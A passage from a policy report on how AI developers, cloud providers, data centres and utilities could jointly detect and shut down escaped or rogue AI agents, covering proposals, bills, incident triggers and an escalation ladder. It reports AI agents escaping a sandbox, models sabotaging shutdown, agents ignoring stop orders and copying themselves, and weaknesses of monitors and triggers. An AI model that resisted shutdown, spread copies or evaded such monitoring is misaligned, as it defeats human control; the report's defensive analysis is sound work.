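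The proposal has four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign a collective agreement. They could all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model failed its tests. Or the law could require both the tests and the pause. By default, the scheme relies on goodwill, but developers could strengthen it by protecting whistleblowers, giving an outside body the power to investigate, or accepting liability for breach of contract.

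None of this requires a cloud company or a utility to do anything. The trigger is a test result rather than an attack in progress, so developers might have days to decide whether a failed test was serious, while responders to an escaped agent might have minutes.

The shared auditor is still worth copying. Each developer's contract would give the auditor the right to notify the other developers, and the developer the right to receive such notices. A similar body could hold contracts with several cloud companies. When one company confirmed that an account was running a suspect AI, the body could send the relevant addresses to the other companies. Alaga and Schuett think a third party might also ease some of the competition-law problems that arise when rivals agree to stop work.

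The proposal does not set the threshold for a dangerous result, which it describes as one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme. It calls for a high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but not one so high that it misses dangerous models. It also does not define which models count as "similar". A joint protocol faces a comparable problem in deciding which accounts are connected to a suspect AI, although a shared credential or address is easier to check than a resemblance between two models.

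ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, an undated campaign-group page apparently from 2023, is less detailed but more sweeping. It proposes procedures that would let companies, governments and international leaders shut down advanced AI systems quickly. One reason it gives is that a developer that notices a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act, which is close to the case for a joint protocol.

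Under one international proposal, a leader who found that an AI system was catastrophically dangerous would tell the other leaders, and all of them would shut down systems trained with nearly as much computing power. The rule is simple, but because it selects systems by size rather than by what they are doing, it would stop large models that had caused no trouble and miss smaller ones that had.

ControlAI's most practical idea is a drill in which companies would shut down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for any that refused. The planned downtime would total ten minutes a year, although restarting large services might take longer. A drill would show which hospitals, banks and other customers had no backup, and whether developers could stop their own services on an agreed date. But it would not test whether anyone could find a suspect AI, or whether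 several providers could act together against it. The plan names no cloud company, data-centre operator or utility. A version for cloud providers could give a harmless test agent accounts at three clouds and measure how long the companies took to find and suspend every account.

### Duties that would reach clouds and data centres

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) comes closer to addressing the firms that own the equipment. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Most of the paper is about how governments could halt dangerous AI development in normal times, but an appendix lists measures for an emergency shutdown.

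Authorities would begin by finding the hardware on which a rogue AI was running, for example by tracing its internet address. To stop it spreading, cloud companies, online financial services and sites for hiring freelancers would check their customers' identities, and might also require proof that they were human. Barnett and colleagues also suggest testing systems for security weaknesses in advance and publicly warning people not to cooperate with rogue AIs.

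If the AI were confined to data centres, they think shutting it down would be fairly straightforward technically. If it had spread to personal computers, they are unsure anyone could. They list electromagnetic weapons, pervasive cyber weapons and shutting off parts of the electrical grid as topics for further research. These options are very destructive, and the uncertainty about whether they would work is a strong argument for acting while the AI is still on rented machines.

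The appendix is an initial list of measures. It doesn't set a trigger, specify which official would give the order, or divide the work among providers. Some of the measures clearly need providers' involvement, such as identity checks, which would have to be in place long before an incident.

The paper's ratings of technical readiness are useful for a joint protocol. Barnett and colleagues give the highest rating to monitoring or restricting AI at the level of the data centre, where they see no technological hurdle. They give the lowest rating to doing so through software or special chip features, or on consumer computers. This fits today's providers, whose most disruptive controls are often the easiest to use. However, Barnett and colleagues' ratings are preliminary estimates, and some software measures, such as suspending a cloud account, are already routine.

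Barnett and colleagues also summarise *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024), a plan to prevent artificial superintelligence for two decades through immediate national measures and an international treaty. Governments would license AI work above set amounts of computing power, prohibit capabilities such as self-improvement, and require developers to justify the safety of their systems. Because the plan mainly aims to keep the most dangerous systems from being built, a joint shutdown protocol would matter most if the plan failed or came too late.

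### Drafting agreements before a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the British policy institute Chatham House, that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding global rules close to impossible for now. They expect that a crisis could change this, and want governments and companies to have agreements ready to use when it does.

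These "off-the-shelf" agreements would have a fixed core setting out their scope and main obligations, and separate parts that officials could select to suit the crisis. They would rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible. The example is a US-led amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Its text was ready years before countries agreed to it in 2016, which made the final negotiation quicker.

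Cloud companies responding to an agent, though, don't have the months that treaty negotiators can take to finish a draft. An unsigned draft would have done little in July, but it could still help a company outside the agreement that suddenly becomes involved, as Modal did. A one-page form, ready to sign, could let such a company receive confidential addresses and preserve evidence without a long discussion between lawyers.

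Wilkinson and colleagues recommend giving governments emergency powers that take effect automatically when defined conditions are met. Officials could then demand data, temporarily restrict operations and contact other countries, subject to court oversight and strict transparency. Companies would agree on "red lines" in advance, and crossing one would lead to synchronised model shutdowns, software patches or circuit breakers. But the paper does not specify the red lines, which would need to be exact before they could trigger automatic powers.

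This paper's proposal comes closest to a joint protocol among providers. It calls for AI companies, and companies in other sectors exposed to AI, to set up collective protocols that clarify who does what in a crisis. It mentions energy and telecommunications companies mainly as participants in information sharing. The rules could be non-binding, and the paper does not specify which firm would cut off what.

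As of March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues described such protocols as something companies should establish, not something they already had. They considered the prospects poor in the current competitive and politicised climate, and suggested presenting a protocol as an apolitical way to gather evidence and maintain stability. The precedents they cite include two accords among technology companies, one on cybersecurity and one on the misuse of AI in elections. Both are much looser than an obligation to cut off a paying customer.

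The term "circuit breaker" could also cause confusion in such an agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues use it for a mechanism inside an AI model that trips when the model starts to produce dangerous output. In Gruetzemacher's scheme, it can mean a nationwide shutdown. Barnett and colleagues use it for safeguards on stock markets, power grids and supply chains that an AI might disrupt. Two companies could promise to install circuit breakers and do different things, so a contract should name the equipment and the action.

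### Bills before the US Congress

The bills now before Congress put the main duty on developers. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to restrict or shut down a system after events such as sabotage of a shutdown instruction. Companies would carry out the order themselves and would have to be able to reduce the system's computing power. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earn their operator at least $500 million a year. A cloud company that sold access to such a system might qualify as an operator, but one that only rented machines to a customer would not. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing,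 so it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

The FRONTIER Act could reach providers more directly. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. The order would bind the developer and anyone else who took part in the suspended activity, which could arguably include a cloud company hosting the model. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, which the seller would control. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track the bill in September, objecting that it could affect everyday uses such as medical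 software.

None of the three had become law by late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and that a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act had outlined a revision but not published its text. Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the shape of their AI policy is still unclear, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (1 December 2026).

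Even if all three passed, they would leave a large gap when someone runs a published or stolen model on rented machines, because that person might ignore an order or be impossible to find. The cloud company could close the account, but apart from the FRONTIER Act's broad wording, nothing in these proposals clearly requires it to.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Whom it binds | What sets it off | What they must do | Who decides | What it leaves open |
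|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher | Facility operators and governments | Loss of control, graded by severity | Trip circuit breakers for accidents; escalate against adversaries | Automatic systems for many accidents; increasingly senior officials for adversaries | How to detect and verify a case; exact lines between classes |
| Alaga and Schuett | Developers | A failed test for dangerous capabilities | Pause work on the model and similar ones | Developers, a shared auditor or a regulator, depending on the version | The danger threshold; which models are similar |
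| ControlAI | Developers and governments | A system becoming too risky | Shut down advanced AI; hold drills twice a year | Companies, regulators or world leaders | What counts as too risky; the role of infrastructure firms |
| Barnett and colleagues, emergency appendix | Mainly governments, with duties for clouds and other services | An emergency involving rogue or misused AI | Trace the AI, limit its spread, shut down hardware | Government authorities | The trigger; which authority; each provider's task |
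| Wilkinson and colleagues | Governments and companies, partly through non-binding rules | Crossing an agreed red line | Share information, restrict operations, shut down models | Governments under emergency powers; companies under their own protocols | The red lines; which company cuts off what |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large commercial operators of costly AI systems | A defined incident outside structured testing | Restrict, slow or shut down the system | Department of Homeland Security | How long an order lasts |
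| FRONTIER Act | Developers and others taking part in the suspended activity | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend or restrict a model | Secretary of Commerce | Whether "others" includes a cloud host |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Sellers of advanced models in the United States | A system becoming uncontrollable | Build in a kill switch | The company | How widely it would apply, which senators dispute |

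## Incident criteria and triggers

Several of these plans leave the trigger vague, partly because they treat classifying an event and acting on it as a single step. Incident criteria only classify an event, while a trigger obliges or authorises someone to act. A smoke alarm is a trigger because people leave the building before anyone knows whether there is a fire, while the categories in the firefighters' later report are criteria.

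A cloud company can classify an event correctly without having any duty to act on it. It can also have a duty to suspend a suspect AI on partial evidence, hours before anyone can classify the event. Parties that had to wait for a full classification would lose those hours.

A reporting duty is also a trigger, but it only requires notifying an authority. Existing laws on AI incidents mostly impose this kind of duty, with deadlines of several days. Their definitions could give companies a common vocabulary, but the drafters did not write them for a cloud company deciding whether to cut off a customer.

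### No agreed thresholds

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues published in July 2025, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should start an emergency response. It also found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs to watch for. Developers' published safety frameworks took different approaches to escalation. The study recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols.

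According to RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants in the crisis exercises put pre-agreed escalation thresholds among their priorities.

Some developers say they have their own thresholds. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found no information on any. However, OpenAI told the institute that its response plans included escalation thresholds. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported a written emergency plan with a threshold, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. Neither company told the institute what its thresholds were, so a cloud company couldn't match its own procedures to them.

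### The official definitions, clause by clause

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, and developers may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on such models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's safety and security chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sorts serious incidents into four groups. The time limit for a first report starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

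California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The most relevant definition from 2026 is in the AI Kill Switch Act, which is still a bill. The events that would allow a federal shutdown order include those in the last two rows of the table, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

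| Source | Event | What a cloud company could tell from its own records |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | That its own service had failed, but rarely that an AI model was the cause |
| EU Code, 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of model weights | That someone had broken into its systems or moved a very large file, but not what the file held |
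| EU Code, 10 days | A death | Nothing |
| EU Code, 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Damage to its own property |
| SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights, or changing or copying them, that results in death or injury | Possibly the copying, but not the injury |
| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Nothing before the news reports |
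| SB 53 | Loss of control that causes death or injury | Nothing, unless the developer called |
| SB 53 | A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Nothing |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A loss-of-control event | That an instruction to stop had failed, if the operator called |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Nothing before the news reports |

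A power company could tell even less. It could check half of the infrastructure clause, because it would know about a blackout almost at once, but its meters wouldn't show whether an AI model had caused it.

Both regimes let outsiders report suspected incidents. Developers that sign the Code must make it easier for third parties to report incidents to them or to the authorities. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from members of the public, which would presumably include a cloud company's staff. Outsiders can use these channels to reach someone who can classify an event, but the recipient doesn't have to reply within the hour.

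### Definitions that wait for harm

Most of the clauses apply only after someone has been harmed. If a cloud company discovered stolen weights running on its machines, SB 53 would not count the theft as a critical safety incident until it had led to a death or injury. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) quotes a slightly wider version that also counts property damage, apparently from the law's chapter on whistleblowers. Under either version, providers would have to wait for the harm that a joint protocol should prevent.

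The EU Code handles this better because it lists the copying of weights as a breach in its own right, whether by an intruder or by the model itself. It also covers cases where the developer only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved. But the Code gives precedence to the AI Act's own definitions, and Gomez and colleagues read the Act's definition of a serious incident as requiring harm in nearly every category. A developer could therefore argue that it need not report a theft that has not yet caused harm. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't settle this because, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, it covers only high-risk systems, which are a separate category under the Act.

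The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the wording of incident criteria matters. As a cyberattack, it falls into the Code's five-day group. If the clock started on 20 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence, a developer following the Code would have had until 25 July to report. Under SB 53, the same event probably didn't count as an incident. Nobody died, the damage was far below $1 billion, and lawyers could argue about whether the agents had deceived their developer or only escaped a sandbox during a hacking test.

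Gomez and colleagues propose a framework of eight criteria to help officials decide whether an incident needs an international response. Under one criterion, officials should escalate immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm, if a model has helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if its weights have leaked, or if its developer has lost control of it. Similarly, the World Health Organization requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

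One justification for acting before harm occurs has three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. Infrastructure providers will often face the first and third conditions, but they will find it much harder to judge whether severe harm is likely.

Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten real incidents. They judged that five needed international escalation, two warranted an alert and three warranted neither. The only case they classed under loss of control was an AI coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work, and they rated it as warranting only an alert. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or its model, which would have made it hard to show that a developer had lost control. The test is weak evidence that the criteria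 work in general, because the people who designed them also scored the incidents, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms, may be a more practical model for providers. Gomez and colleagues report that its thresholds include effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, an outage longer than 24 hours, and losses above €100,000. A bank can check all of these from its own records. It must also add together incidents that share a root cause, whereas SB 53 considers each incident separately. Cloud companies could similarly count linked accounts, affected providers and failed instructions to stop, and combine signals that mean little on their own.

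Providers can agree on a few narrow triggers without a complete severity scale, and waiting for one would be a mistake. Gomez and colleagues conclude that good definitions and data have to come before triggers, which seems right for severity scales that cover every kind of harm.

### Automatic, presumptive and discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger starts an action without a human decision, as when a stock exchange halts trading because prices have fallen by a set percentage. It is the fastest kind of trigger, but nobody looks for an innocent explanation before it takes effect.

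A discretionary trigger leads to action only if someone orders it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an official would decide whether to order a shutdown. Similarly, the software company MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Discretion lets people consider context, but it can also delay action, as when OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the June alert.

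With a presumptive trigger, action follows unless someone cancels it in time. The main difference from a discretionary trigger is that if everyone hesitates, the suspect AI is halted rather than left running.

OpenAI adopted a rule close to this after the July incident, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how it works. Detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which review the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If a violation of a critical security boundary seems likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within another 30 minutes that the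 alert is false.

The rule covers training by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, OpenAI requires the monitoring whenever the model uses tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

If this rule had been in force on 19 July and the 12:03 alert had paged those teams, a pause would have been due at 12:33 unless they could rule out a real incident. OpenAI began stopping the runs about five hours after that, so in theory the rule is a large improvement.

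A person still has to pause the activity, though, so the rule isn't strictly presumptive. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the teams as "required" to pause, while OpenAI says they are "expected" to. OpenAI doesn't say what happens if nobody answers the page. Under a stricter rule, software would pause the activity after 30 minutes unless someone had cancelled the pause.

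In a letter to members of Congress dated 2 September, OpenAI describes tiered responses, with "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as the end goal (quoted in Goryachev, 2026, *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*). People would then decide only the less severe cases.

A cloud company could not copy the 30-minute rule unchanged. OpenAI's staff can read what an agent did and often some of its reasoning, so they have a fair chance of recognising a false alert in half an hour. A cloud company usually can't see inside a customer's account, so if it had to prove an alert false, it would nearly always fail and have to suspend the customer. A pause at OpenAI also disrupts its own research, whereas a suspension by a cloud company would mostly harm someone else's business.

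A fairer version would let the customer supply the proof. The cloud company would call a contact the customer had named in advance and suspend the activity if that person could not explain it within the 30 minutes. Small firms without night staff would struggle to respond in time, so they might need a longer period or a milder first measure than suspension.

### What a good trigger needs

The parties must be able to observe the triggering signal themselves. A cloud company can look up an address in its traffic records, but not "materially increased catastrophic risk." Alerts from a developer's monitoring could sometimes help. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for business customers, notes that an alert may arrive without a reason, including when the customer has chosen not to let OpenAI retain its data. A cloud company that received such an alert second-hand would know that something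 was wrong but have very little to check.

A good trigger is also hard to dispute. A shared credential meets this standard because two companies can check in seconds whether they hold the same one. Deceptive behaviour by an agent is a worse trigger because the companies could argue for weeks about whether it occurred, and a customer with a large contract would probably dispute it too.

The signal should be hard to forge and hard for a suspect AI to avoid producing. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is weak on this point because, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out, research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that the reasoning does not always reflect the model's real goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told the magazine that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. Anthropic tested its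 own automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. According to Axios, the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. Network records are harder to evade because an agent cannot use a remote machine without exchanging traffic with it.

Finally, the trigger has to come early enough for the response to matter. This often conflicts with the other requirements, because early evidence tends to be ambiguous. The trigger for the World Bank's pandemic bonds, for example, was precise and public but came too late.

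The World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds in 2017, along with $105 million of similar contracts, to get money quickly to poor countries during an epidemic. Investors received high interest but lost some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. For a coronavirus, the outbreak had to have lasted at least 12 weeks and killed at least 250 people, including at least 20 in a second country. It also had to be growing fast enough to pass a statistical test. An outside firm checked the conditions using published figures, which left little room for dispute between investors and governments.

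By the start of February 2020, Covid-19 had killed more than 250 people and the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency. But the 12 weeks did not end until late March. The outbreak met the last condition on 31 March, the bank confirmed this in mid-April, and the bonds and contracts then paid out about $196 million. Critics said the money came too late to help countries prepare, which was much of its purpose. They had already objected during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that began in 2018, which killed more than 2,000 people but never triggered a payout because too few people died in a second country.

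The conditions protected investors, who would have wanted even higher interest, or would not have bought the bonds, if they could lose their money over an outbreak that soon died out. Cloud customers will also want protection against losing service over a brief anomaly. But every condition adds delay, and the bonds required all of them to hold at once. A joint protocol that required confirmed damage, three affected clouds and a day of continuous activity would be precise, but it would have missed most of the July break-in, because the agents took control of several clusters within a day.

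A better approach is to let early, ambiguous evidence trigger small measures, such as preserving records and calling the customer. The parties can then reserve the demanding conditions for measures that would do more harm if mistaken.

### Three sample triggers

These drafts show how providers might turn the requirements into contract language:

1. Copied weights. A developer's records show that at least a tenth of a model's unpublished weights has gone to an address at a participating cloud company. Two named officers at the developer confirm that nobody authorised the transfer, and the cloud company confirms which account held the address at the time.
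2. Linked agents. Two cloud companies find the same private credential or control address in the records of accounts they host. An operator or a victim has also reported that the agents are acting without permission.
3. Declared loss of control. A named officer at a developer states, through a channel the parties have already tested, that the developer cannot stop a particular model or group of agents. The officer lists the accounts, keys and addresses involved.

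The triggers for copied weights and linked agents would be presumptive, so the affected cloud companies would act unless someone cleared up the matter within a set time. The developer has discretion over whether to make the declaration, but once made, it automatically triggers action by the providers that receive it.

| Trigger | Clear case | Borderline case | Innocent look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
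| Copied weights | An unreleased model's weights go overnight to an account that someone opened the day before with a stolen card. It fires. | The developer sees an encrypted transfer of about the right size but can't tell what was in it. It doesn't fire, but the developer can warn the cloud company. | A contractor moves a backup to a new cloud on schedule. It doesn't fire if the developer keeps an up-to-date list of approved transfers. |
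| Linked agents | An agent ignores its operator's instruction to stop and keeps running at two clouds under one credential. It fires. | Both clouds find the credential, but one account belongs to a victim whose machine the agents have taken over. It fires, and the measure should spare the victim's other work. | A retailer runs copies of an agent at two clouds so that each can restart the other. It doesn't fire, because nobody has complained. |
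| Declared loss of control | Stolen copies of a model keep working on rented machines after the developer has revoked every key. It fires. | The developer has stopped every copy it knows about but suspects there are more. It doesn't fire, but the developer can ask for a search. | The developer's control panel is down while the agents work normally. It doesn't fire if the officer has to check the agents first. |

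Cloud companies can see little of what their customers do, so under the draft on copied weights, each party would confirm only what it can see. The draft's weak point is its reliance on the destination address. A thief could send the file to a machine outside the scheme and then on to a participating cloud, and the developer's records would show only the first destination. A thief could also send the file in small pieces, though adding up transfers over several weeks, much as DORA adds up related incidents, would make this harder. The limit of a tenth is also arbitrary. A much lower limit would catch more thefts in progress, but it would also flag more engineers copying small samples for routine tests.

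An intruder can copy stolen weights again within hours of receiving them, so even this trigger may come late. It would still come far earlier than one based on SB 53's definition, which requires a death or injury.

The most important condition in the trigger for linked agents is the complaint. Without it, the trigger would catch every company that follows the good practice of running software at two clouds as a precaution. But a criminal who deliberately runs harmful agents at two clouds won't complain about them, and the victims may not notice for days. In July, a complaint from Hugging Face would probably have come too late to protect its own servers.

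The condition also needs careful wording, because many unrelated customers contact the same public services. A match on one of the public paste sites that the agents used in July would have linked them to thousands of innocent people. A private credential, or a server that only the suspect agents contact, is much better evidence.

A developer's declaration would be very hard to dispute, since few companies would falsely admit that they had lost control of their own product. An impostor might send a false declaration in the developer's name, so providers should call back on a separate line and require confirmation from a second officer. The officers also need to check whether the agents are still running. OpenAI warns its business customers that a successfully registered pause does not confirm that execution has stopped. Likewise, a missing confirmation does not show that an agent has escaped.

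The main problem with declarations is that they will come late or not at all. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting because developers hold nearly all the early evidence for most kinds of AI incident and have the least incentive to report it. Congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill along these lines, the AI Incident Reporting Act, in late June 2026 (Nextgov, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). Even with mandatory reporting, developers can report only the incidents they notice.

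Providers could reduce their dependence on the developer by adding a right to ask it about suspicious accounts. A cloud company would send the developer the account's key or address and, within 30 minutes, be told that the activity is authorised, unauthorised or not recognised. If the developer didn't answer, the cloud company could treat the account as suspect under its own rules, without obliging anyone else to act. This would cost little to set up, and it would work even when the developer was reluctant to disclose a problem, unavailable or waiting for legal advice.

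## The joint response: who acts, in what order, and when service returns

Once a trigger has fired, the providers have to stop the suspect AI without relying on it to obey an instruction to stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an experiment with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial, and nobody knows how often models resist in ordinary use. But a protocol that needs the agent's cooperation could fail in the cases that matter most.

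As Perez points out, the harness that turns a model's output into actions is conventional software, so whatever the model writes, a provider can stop it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection.

The law gives little guidance on coordinating a shutdown. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments, including laws, technical standards and company frameworks. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system or service, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to keep or when operation may resume. The parties to a joint protocol would have to settle these points themselves.

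### Cutting an agent off from its model

The best official advice on where to cut off an AI agent comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026 and plans to replace it with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* gives the fullest summary. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. It warns that, besides stopping the agent's own process, they may need to restrict its network access and interrupt its communications with the infrastructure that runs the model.

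Stopping the harness on one machine, as an engineer might do, doesn't stop copies on other machines. The developer can cut off the model for every copy that uses the agent's keys at once by refusing requests from those keys. The cloud companies still need to block the copies' internet access so that none can switch to another company's model. Scripts the agent has already left on other machines may keep running, although they can't work out anything new without a model.

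The NCSC also recommends separating, where possible, the machines on which agents act, the supporting infrastructure, and the service that runs the model. Responders can then cut the connections between them. If someone runs stolen weights and the harness on the same rented machine, there is no such connection to cut, and the cloud company has to isolate or stop the machine itself.

The advice is mainly for organisations that build environments for their own agents, not for a cloud company with thousands of customers it barely knows. Some of it would still help a cloud company. If each agent has its own identity, the company can suspend that identity without affecting the customer's staff or other software. The NCSC also encourages organisations to make their agents' traffic easy to trace, such as by using internet addresses that outsiders can look up. A provider could then find within minutes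 the right person to call. An agent that has secretly rented its own machines would not label its traffic, so this would mostly help clear innocent customers quickly.

### Five steps

A joint protocol could arrange its measures in a five-step escalation ladder. The times below are rough estimates for a provider with trained staff on duty. Nobody seems to have published measurements across several firms.

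| Step | Who acts | Time needed | Who else loses service | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs | Every party with relevant records | Minutes | Nobody | Delete the copies when the case closes |
| Suspend credentials | Developer for model keys; cloud company for accounts and machines | Seconds to minutes | Other software that uses the same credentials | Issue new credentials |
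| Isolate the network | Cloud company; a carrier only if the cloud company can't | Minutes | Users of anything on the isolated machines | Restore the saved network settings in stages |
| Freeze or stop the servers | Cloud company, or data-centre operator for a tenant's own equipment | Minutes for a few machines, longer for hundreds | Users of anything on those machines | Restart from a clean copy |
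| Power down a site | Data-centre operator, with the utility if necessary | Minutes in an emergency, hours for an orderly shutdown | Everyone who depends on the building | Restore power, then restart and check each system, over hours or days |

Preserving logs doesn't disrupt anyone's service, so providers can do it on weak evidence. The NCSC lists the agent's transcripts, access logs and network traffic among the useful records, and recommends protecting them and, where possible, making them impossible to alter. Each provider should copy them somewhere the suspect credentials cannot reach, because an agent with administrator access could delete or change the originals. The protocol can require a provider to keep a customer's records without letting anyone read them until there is better evidence. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services contain a simple version of this step. According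 to Perez, a provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and store the records.

Suspending credentials is fast but easy to do incompletely. On some systems, an open session continues after the company disables the password or key used to start it. The NCSC advises giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime, which limits this problem. It also suggests that a separate program add the credential to each request, so the agent never sees it and can't pass it to a copy of itself. Responders should replace suspended credentials instead of reactivating them, because the agent may have left a copy somewhere, as happened at OpenAI in July.

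Network isolation leaves the machine running but stops it from reaching anything else. The cloud company needs to close existing connections as well as block new ones, since a firewall change does not always interrupt a connection already in progress. A carrier is a poor substitute for the cloud company because, although it can block an address, many unrelated customers may share that address and the agent may soon have another.

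Investigators would usually prefer a frozen server to a stopped one. Freezing keeps the machine's memory, which may include encryption keys, running programs and the addresses of other copies. Stopping the machine loses the memory but keeps the disk, while deleting it may lose both. Freezing is harder on machines with AI chips, because ordinary tools for copying a machine often miss the chips' own memory. If the provider can't freeze such a machine quickly, it should isolate the machine and copy what it can before stopping it.

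Powering down a site should be a last resort, for cases where the cloud company has lost control of its own management systems or can't tell which machines to stop. A utility usually can't do it alone, because large data centres have batteries and generators that take over when the grid supply fails. If only the utility acted, the surrounding area might lose power while the suspect AI kept running. The operator has to switch off the backup supply too.

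Gruetzemacher orders the targets slightly differently, ranking them roughly from least to most damage their shutdown would do to everyone else, with data centres first, then networks, then power. This makes sense for large shutdowns, since closing one data centre does less harm than disconnecting a national network. For a single account, isolating the network should generally come before stopping the servers, because isolation is easier to reverse and destroys less evidence.

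### Acting at the same moment

Responders don't have to try every step of the ladder in turn. If a thief is running stolen weights on ten machines, the cloud company can preserve the logs and isolate all ten at once. It matters more that providers take each disruptive step together. Perez warns that stopping an agentic system at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

In the invented case of the accounting firm, the engineer probably destroyed the best record of where the other copy was by deleting the Northcloud server. Isolating the server would have kept the evidence, but Southcloud's copy would still have lost contact with it and started another copy.

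With a joint protocol, the morning might go like this:

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The engineer reports to Northcloud that the agent has ignored an instruction to stop |
| 09:05 | Northcloud checks her identity and preserves its logs, without touching the server |
| 09:10 | Northcloud sends the server's contacts to Southcloud and the developer, who preserve their own records |
| 09:25 | Southcloud finds the matching account, and the developer finds both model keys |
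| 09:30 | The developer suspends both keys while the two clouds isolate both servers |
| 09:35 | The clouds freeze the servers, copy them and search for a third copy |

Under this approach, the agent keeps running for half an hour after the report. That is probably acceptable if it is only renting small servers, but it would be unacceptable if the agent were deleting a hospital's records. The protocol should therefore let a provider isolate an agent immediately to stop serious harm, even if this alerts other copies, and should set a short limit on any wait. Thirty minutes is a reasonable starting point, though only exercises could show whether providers can find the linked accounts in that time.

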